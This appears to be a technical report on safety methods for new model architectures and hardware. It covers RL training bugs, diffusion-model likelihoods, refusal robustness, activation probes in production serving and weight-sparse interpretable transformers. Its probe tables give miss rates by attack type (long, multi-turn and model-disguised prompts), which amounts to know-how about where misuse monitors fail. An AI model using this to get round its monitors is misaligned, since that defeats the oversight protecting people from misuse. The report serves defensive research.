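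LMSYS trained Kimi K3 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. K3 solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 competition before training and 23 after 60 steps. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens counted as wrong, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner. The KL divergence between the programs stayed at about 0.002 nats per token, which is higher than Ma and colleagues measured in Qwen3 before replay. The run shows that reinforcement learning works on K3, but it was too short to show that training would stay stable, since the earliest collapse Ma and colleagues saw came at step 60.

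*Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes a bug caused by K3's attention residuals. Raymond Feng and Lucca Bertoncini, who trained all of K3's weights, work at Applied Compute, a company that sells this kind of training. To save time, the inference program multiplies two sets of weights when it starts and stores the product, which layers use to choose among earlier outputs. Training changed the weights but not the stored product, so K3 wrote answers using an outdated rule for choosing which outputs to read, and no error appeared. Recalculating the product after every update fixed the bug.

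LMSYS guarded against such silent errors by scoring one fixed answer in both programs after every training step. If training changes the answer's probability in one program but not in the other, the new weights aren't having their full effect. Without this check, a developer who tracked only math scores could miss a bug that made the model less likely to refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

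Training a hybrid as an agent can also take more computation. Attempts at the same task often share a long beginning. To process it only once, the software needs the recurrent state at the point where the attempts diverge. *HARTS* (2026) reports that ordinary training software doesn't provide recurrent states from partway through a text, and describes a system for sharing them.

### Estimating probabilities for diffusion models

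In text diffusion models, even a perfectly consistent program can't easily compute the probability that training needs. The common kind of text diffusion model starts with every position in the answer hidden and fills in some each round. It can reach the same answer by filling in the positions in many different orders, and the answer's probability depends on all of them. A 100-token answer has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders even if the model fills in one token at a time.

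For example, a model that picks the order of tokens at random can produce the two-token answer "a b" in two ways. If it starts with "a", it might assign a probability of 0.5 to "a" and then 0.8 to "b", which gives this path a probability of 0.4. If it starts with "b", the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.5, which gives 0.1. The answer's probability is the average of the two, 0.25. Developers usually average the logarithms instead, which here gives −1.61, equivalent to a probability of 0.20. This average is a lower bound on the true log-probability.

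For real answers they have to estimate the bound too. The program picks a number m between 1 and n, hides m of the answer's n tokens at random, runs the network once and computes

(n / m) × Σ log p(hidden token | everything visible)

In the example, hiding both tokens gives −2.30, hiding only a gives −1.39, and hiding only b gives −0.45. The average over many draws is −1.61, but a single draw could suggest a probability anywhere from 0.10 to 0.64.

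Direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, puts four such numbers into its loss:

loss = −log σ(β [log p(y₊)/p_ref(y₊) − log p(y₋)/p_ref(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the other one, p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An ordinary model needs one pass through the network for each of the four probabilities, while a diffusion model that averages eight draws for each needs 32 passes in total. Noise in the estimates also biases the loss, even if each estimate is right on average, because the loss is a curved function of them. Training for LLaDA 1.5, a diffusion model from 2025, reduced the noise by hiding the same positions for the trained model and the frozen copy, so that much of the error cancels.

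The same trick matters in reinforcement learning. In the two-token example, estimating p_new and p_old with different hidden positions could give a ratio of 6.4 even when the weights haven't changed, while using the same positions gives exactly 1. The 2025 system d1 reduces the computation to one pass by hiding the whole answer and treating its tokens as independent. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, less than half the true probability.

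Developers can also record the order in which the model filled in the positions and compute the exact probability of that path. This resembles replaying routes in an MoE model and has similar drawbacks. It needs a pass for every round, and the updated model might no longer choose the same order.

### Is the trained behaviour equally robust?

Nearly all of these experiments trained models on mathematics or code, where software can check the answers. They show that the training update can work on a new architecture, but a model that learns to refuse harmful requests during training could still be easier to persuade to comply afterwards.

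The most direct evidence comes from *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), which compared how a state-space model, a transformer, another recurrent model and a hybrid represent refusal. It found that a rotation, which can turn a set of vectors but not stretch it, aligned one model's representations with another's. The best place to read the refusal direction depended on the architecture, so researchers have to estimate the direction again for each new design. Steering with this direction whenever a detector flagged a harmful prompt made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) less successful in all four models. But a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector worked just as well, so steering added no further protection. A shared representation of refusal also doesn't show that the four models would resist jailbreaks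 equally well after the same training.

Comparing released models can't settle this either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found large differences in robustness between model families, but also found that post-training and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) affect safety. These effects can be large even when the architecture stays the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often versions of one 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, gave unsafe answers on two benchmarks.

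| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning on example answers | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after all stages | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The later stages doubled the Instruct version's rate on AILuminate. Preference training, which came between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, made both versions less safe, presumably because its data rewarded other qualities. A researcher comparing a hybrid and a transformer that were trained differently could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of architecture.

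Olmo 3 has a close hybrid counterpart, described in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). This 7-billion-parameter model replaces three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3 7B. Its developers fine-tuned it and trained it on preferences, but they did not study how the hybrid design affects safety. There seem to be no controlled comparisons yet of refusal, honesty or the generalisation of trained behaviour across dense, MoE, hybrid and diffusion models.

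Alignment training may work somewhat differently in new architectures. Researchers have found that safety behaviour in some mixture-of-experts (MoE) models is concentrated in a few experts. In ordinary language models, refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer, because each later word builds on them. A diffusion model can fill in the end of an answer before the beginning, so the same refusal training could make it more or less robust than an ordinary model.

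## Does the hardware itself help or hinder safety methods?

Probes and steering vectors have worked on new architectures in experiments. To use them on live traffic, a developer also needs access to the activations inside a serving program that engineers have tuned for speed. Accelerators therefore affect which safety methods run efficiently, as well as which architectures those methods have to work on.

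### Why activations are hard to reach

A researcher who studies a small model usually attaches a hook, a short function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. Serving programs avoid such interruptions by recording the GPU's whole sequence of operations once and replaying it with fixed memory addresses, so the GPU doesn't wait for the CPU. They also pack tokens from many users into one table, so a tool that steers one conversation has to identify which rows belong to it. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes a plug-in for the open-source serving program vLLM, reports that standard vLLM prevents most steering methods that modify internal states.

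Some of a model's internal values never reach main memory, because engineers fuse several operations into one. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens when a tool reads different values in a small Qwen model. Reading the residual stream left the model's output identical to the last bit. Reading the queries or keys changed the output slightly, because it disrupted a fused operation and could force the chip to round numbers it would otherwise keep at higher precision. The attention scores weren't available, because FlashAttention discards them.

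In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that the model already writes every value they need to memory, except attention scores. They built a version of FlashAttention that also returns the largest attention weights. A weight's final size depends on a sum over all the tokens. That sum only grows as the program processes more tokens, so a weight can only shrink after it first appears. The program can therefore drop any weight that starts below a threshold, and check the rest once the sum is complete. Each query's weights add up to one, so a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 weights per query in each head, however long the text is.

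Software designed to read a model's activations slows the model only slightly. Yu and colleagues' tool slowed batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 percent and live serving by about 6 percent. vLLM itself can now save hidden states, but Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* presents this mainly as a way to train the draft models used in speculative decoding. A monitor would need vectors for both the prompt and the text the model generates, but the documented version saves them only for the prompt, according to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes Yu and colleagues' tool as an alternative.

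### Reading Kimi K3 while it runs

Kimi K3 is too large for one GPU, which until recently was enough to rule out many interpretability tools. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes interpretability and steering as largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU serving of models above 10 billion parameters. Newer software such as *vLLM-Lens* supports probes and steering with all the common ways of splitting a model across chips.

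LMSYS divides K3 in different ways for different stages. For reading prompts, it puts about 12 consecutive layers on each of eight GPUs. This suits a linear probe that reads every layer, because its score is a sum with one term per layer:

w · h = Σₗ wₗ · hₗ

Each GPU can add up the terms for its own layers and pass on a single number. During generation, LMSYS can instead divide the KV cache by token position, so each GPU holds the entries for every eighth token and none has a complete row of attention scores.

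When several GPUs share a layer, each computes part of the output, and they then add the parts together. LMSYS fused this step with the residual addition and the normalisation that follows. This fusion and faster data exchange together raised K3's speed for a single user from 74.5 to 84.3 tokens a second. Because of the fusion, the layer's output may never exist separately in memory, although circuit analysis often needs it. Within one of K3's blocks, a tool could recover the output, with some rounding error, by subtracting the running sum before the layer from the sum after it.

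Low precision causes smaller problems. According to SGLang, K3's experts use 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, while attention and the routers use higher precision. In a common 8-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are an eighth apart, so adding 0.05 to an input of 1 has no effect after rounding. A steering vector would probably still have most of its effect, because it changes thousands of numbers and some of them will round differently. But a developer who fits a probe on a 16-bit copy of a model should recheck the probe on the version users get.

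The recurrent state is the hardest part to save. The GPU overwrites it at every token, and copying it during an update could mix old and new values. LMSYS schedules each copy between the operations that change the state. It saves a copy after each chunk of the prompt and at set intervals during generation, and keeps only a few. To get the state at a particular token, a researcher would have to load the nearest earlier copy and replay the tokens since then, using exactly the same formulas as the server.

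Speculative decoding could also mislead a probe. In a typical step on LMSYS's chat workload, K3 checked eight drafted tokens and rejected five. The GPU computes activations for all eight, so a probe that keeps a running average must discard the rejected tokens' scores.

### What probes and storage cost

A linear probe on one layer of K3 multiplies 7,168 numbers by 7,168 weights and adds the results, which takes about 14,000 operations per token. K3 does about 208 billion operations per token, two for each of its 104 billion active parameters, so the probe adds one part in 14.5 million to the computation. Probing all 93 layers takes 1.3 million operations, or one part in 156,000.

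A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs much more computation and memory. With a million features on a single layer, computing the feature strengths would take 14.3 billion operations per token, about 7 percent of K3's own computation. The encoder weights alone would take up 14 GB. SAEs also need large working buffers that compete with the KV cache for memory, so Blum and colleagues' system returns this memory to the cache whenever the SAE is off.

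Activations also take a lot of space to store. The table shows how much K3's activations would take at two bytes per number, except for the last two rows, which use LMSYS's sizes for the recurrent layers.

| What the software saves | Per token | For 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache, for comparison | 27 KiB | 27 GiB |
| The vector at one layer | 14 KiB | 14 GiB |
| The embedding and eight block sums | 126 KiB | 126 GiB |
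| The vectors at all 93 layers | 1.3 MiB | 1.3 TiB |
| The inputs to every recurrent update | 6.5 MiB | 6.5 TiB |
| The recurrent state after every token | 414 MiB | 414 TiB |

LMSYS reports a throughput of 2,633 tokens a second per GPU. At that rate, saving the activation vectors at all 93 layers would produce about 300 TB per GPU each day. A monitor should therefore compute its score immediately and discard the vectors. If researchers later need the activations, they can run the saved text through the model again, which uses computation instead of storage.

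Developers get the activations for training probes in different ways. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read a single layer and recommend storing its activations on disk. They contrast this with Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who read every layer and generate the activations again during training. Kramár and colleagues found that, even with one layer, texts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in their TPUs' memory. Training on such texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

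### Probes in production at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used their findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. The table compares error rates for a simple linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The last row is a weighted average over all their tests, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

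| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
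| Weighted average | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens hid the few harmful ones. The selected probe scores every ten-token window and keeps the highest score. The averaging problem will become more common as recurrent and sparse layers reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts.

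The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Sending Flash the 8 percent of prompts for which the probe's scores were least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. The ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. When missed attacks counted a fifth as much, the same kind of probe had an error of 0.88 percent and Flash 1.32 percent. Neither detected disguised attacks well.

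Some of these probes use attention to decide which tokens matter, but they don't need a growing cache. Suppose a probe's head gives each new token a score s and a value v. It can keep its current output A and the sum Z of the exponentials so far, and update them with

Z′ = Z + eˢ

A′ = A + (eˢ / Z′)(v − A)

This is the same idea as in FlashAttention. Each head needs two stored numbers, however long the text is.

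Anthropic's system looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores each exchange while the model writes. If the score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The full system used 3.5 percent as much computation as Anthropic's previous classifiers.

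Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the previous system. At the old rate they would have found three or four, so the improvement may be partly luck. A test on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks provides better evidence for the probe. In that test, a probe combined with a classifier did better than two classifiers combined. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers.

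These systems detect misuse by people. Hollinsworth and colleagues use probes to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, but warn that false positives may make these probes hard to deploy. Google and Anthropic have not published the full architectures of the models they monitor, so readers can't tell from their results how well production probes handle recurrent layers.

### Chips with fixed functions or fixed weights

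All the serving tools described above run on GPUs, where software controls what gets written to memory. Etched's transformer-only chip and Taalas's chip with built-in weights give up some of that control for speed. Claims about what safety tools could do on these chips rest mostly on inference from their designs.

A fixed-function chip can load new weights, so alignment training and fact editing should work as usual. If the chip supports biases, which are sets of numbers that layers add to their outputs, a developer could also build a constant steering vector into a layer's bias. Reading activations is harder unless the designers provided a way to send them off the chip. A developer could work around this by adding a probe's weights to the unembedding matrix as an extra row, so that the chip computes the probe's score as the logit of an extra token. This works only for a probe that reads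 the final vector, and only if the chip outputs its logits.

That workaround fails when the weights are fixed, and developers can't retrain the model itself. But Taalas says its Llama chip supports LoRA, so they can train small matrices that work alongside the fixed weights. This gives them some ability to correct a dangerous behaviour, though probably less than full retraining would. Filters and monitors that read text would still work. A developer could also run the same text through a copy of the model on a GPU and apply probes there, though this requires an extra pass and can't steer the original. A small advantage of fixed weights is that a probe would go out of date only if the developer changed the added matrices.

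### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can also design networks to be easier to understand, but developers can use these designs in large models only if they run efficiently on existing chips. Barez and colleagues list several approaches that make a model's features, weights or attention sparse during training. In the best-known example of sparse weights, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model has less room to spread one concept over many neurons.

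Training starts with a dense model. After each update, the software keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it keeps fewer and fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. It also limits activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at any point.

To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of model parts that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activation. These sets, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predicted text equally well.

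The quotation mark circuit has only nine connections. The first feed-forward layer produces one signal that marks an opening quote and another that indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing quote.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had seen is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*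 (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. But even Gao and colleagues' simplest circuits took about a day each to interpret, and harder tasks produced messier circuits.

### Why scattered zeros are expensive

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of that computation is multiplication by zero, because an H100's matrix units work on whole tiles of up to 128 × 256 numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a tile of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights out of 32,768.

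The chip's general-purpose cores can skip zeros, but they do about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the matrix units. If skipping took no extra time, the general-purpose cores would be faster whenever fewer than 6 percent of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they are faster only below about 1 percent, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time.

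NVIDIA's chips support one form of sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, because the chip skips only half the weights even if 999 in 1,000 are zero. Gao and colleagues usually got less than a twofold speedup.

Better hardware alone would speed up training only to a limited extent. Each weight matrix takes part in three multiplications of about equal size. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third works out how each weight should change. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because the software has to check whether any weight it set to zero should become nonzero again. Even if the first two took no time on a new chip, the three together would still take about a third as long as before. Reducing that time further would need a new training method, such as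 one that reconsiders the zeros only occasionally.

A chip designed for scattered weights could help a finished model more, since it would fetch only the nonzero weights. But it would need wiring to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that an ordinary chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered weights can never run as efficiently as dense ones. Such a chip would also be hard to justify commercially, since a new chip needs years of steady demand to pay off and no commercial model uses this kind of sparsity.

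Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They suggest using this method for a narrow subject such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

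### Sparsity in blocks

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers avoid the hardware problem because they skip whole experts, about 98 percent of them in K3. The matrices inside each chosen expert are still dense, so they suit the matrix units. Herbst and colleagues cite several designs that use MoE-style layers or sparsity to give each part of a model a single meaning. These designs could run on chips and software developers already have.

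Skipping some experts doesn't simplify the connections inside the others, however. A neuron in one of K3's experts has 3,584 inputs, while a neuron in the sparsest of Gao and colleagues' models has only a few. Routing limits which neurons can matter for a token, but a researcher still has to work out what each one computes. MoE designs are therefore unlikely to produce circuits with nine connections.

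A compromise would be to set whole tiles of weights to zero, which chips could skip efficiently. The neurons in a tile would then have to read the same inputs, which could bring back some of the mixing that scattered zeros prevent. Using tiles might also make the model worse. When Gao and colleagues tried a faster, approximate way to choose the largest weights, it accidentally favoured certain patterns within the matrix, which made training worse.

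They are more hopeful about combining the two kinds of sparsity in an MoE model whose experts have sparse weights. Routing would limit how many weights run at once, so each expert might keep more nonzero weights without mixing concepts. The zeros inside the experts would still be scattered, but if the experts needed fewer of them, the chip would waste less work.
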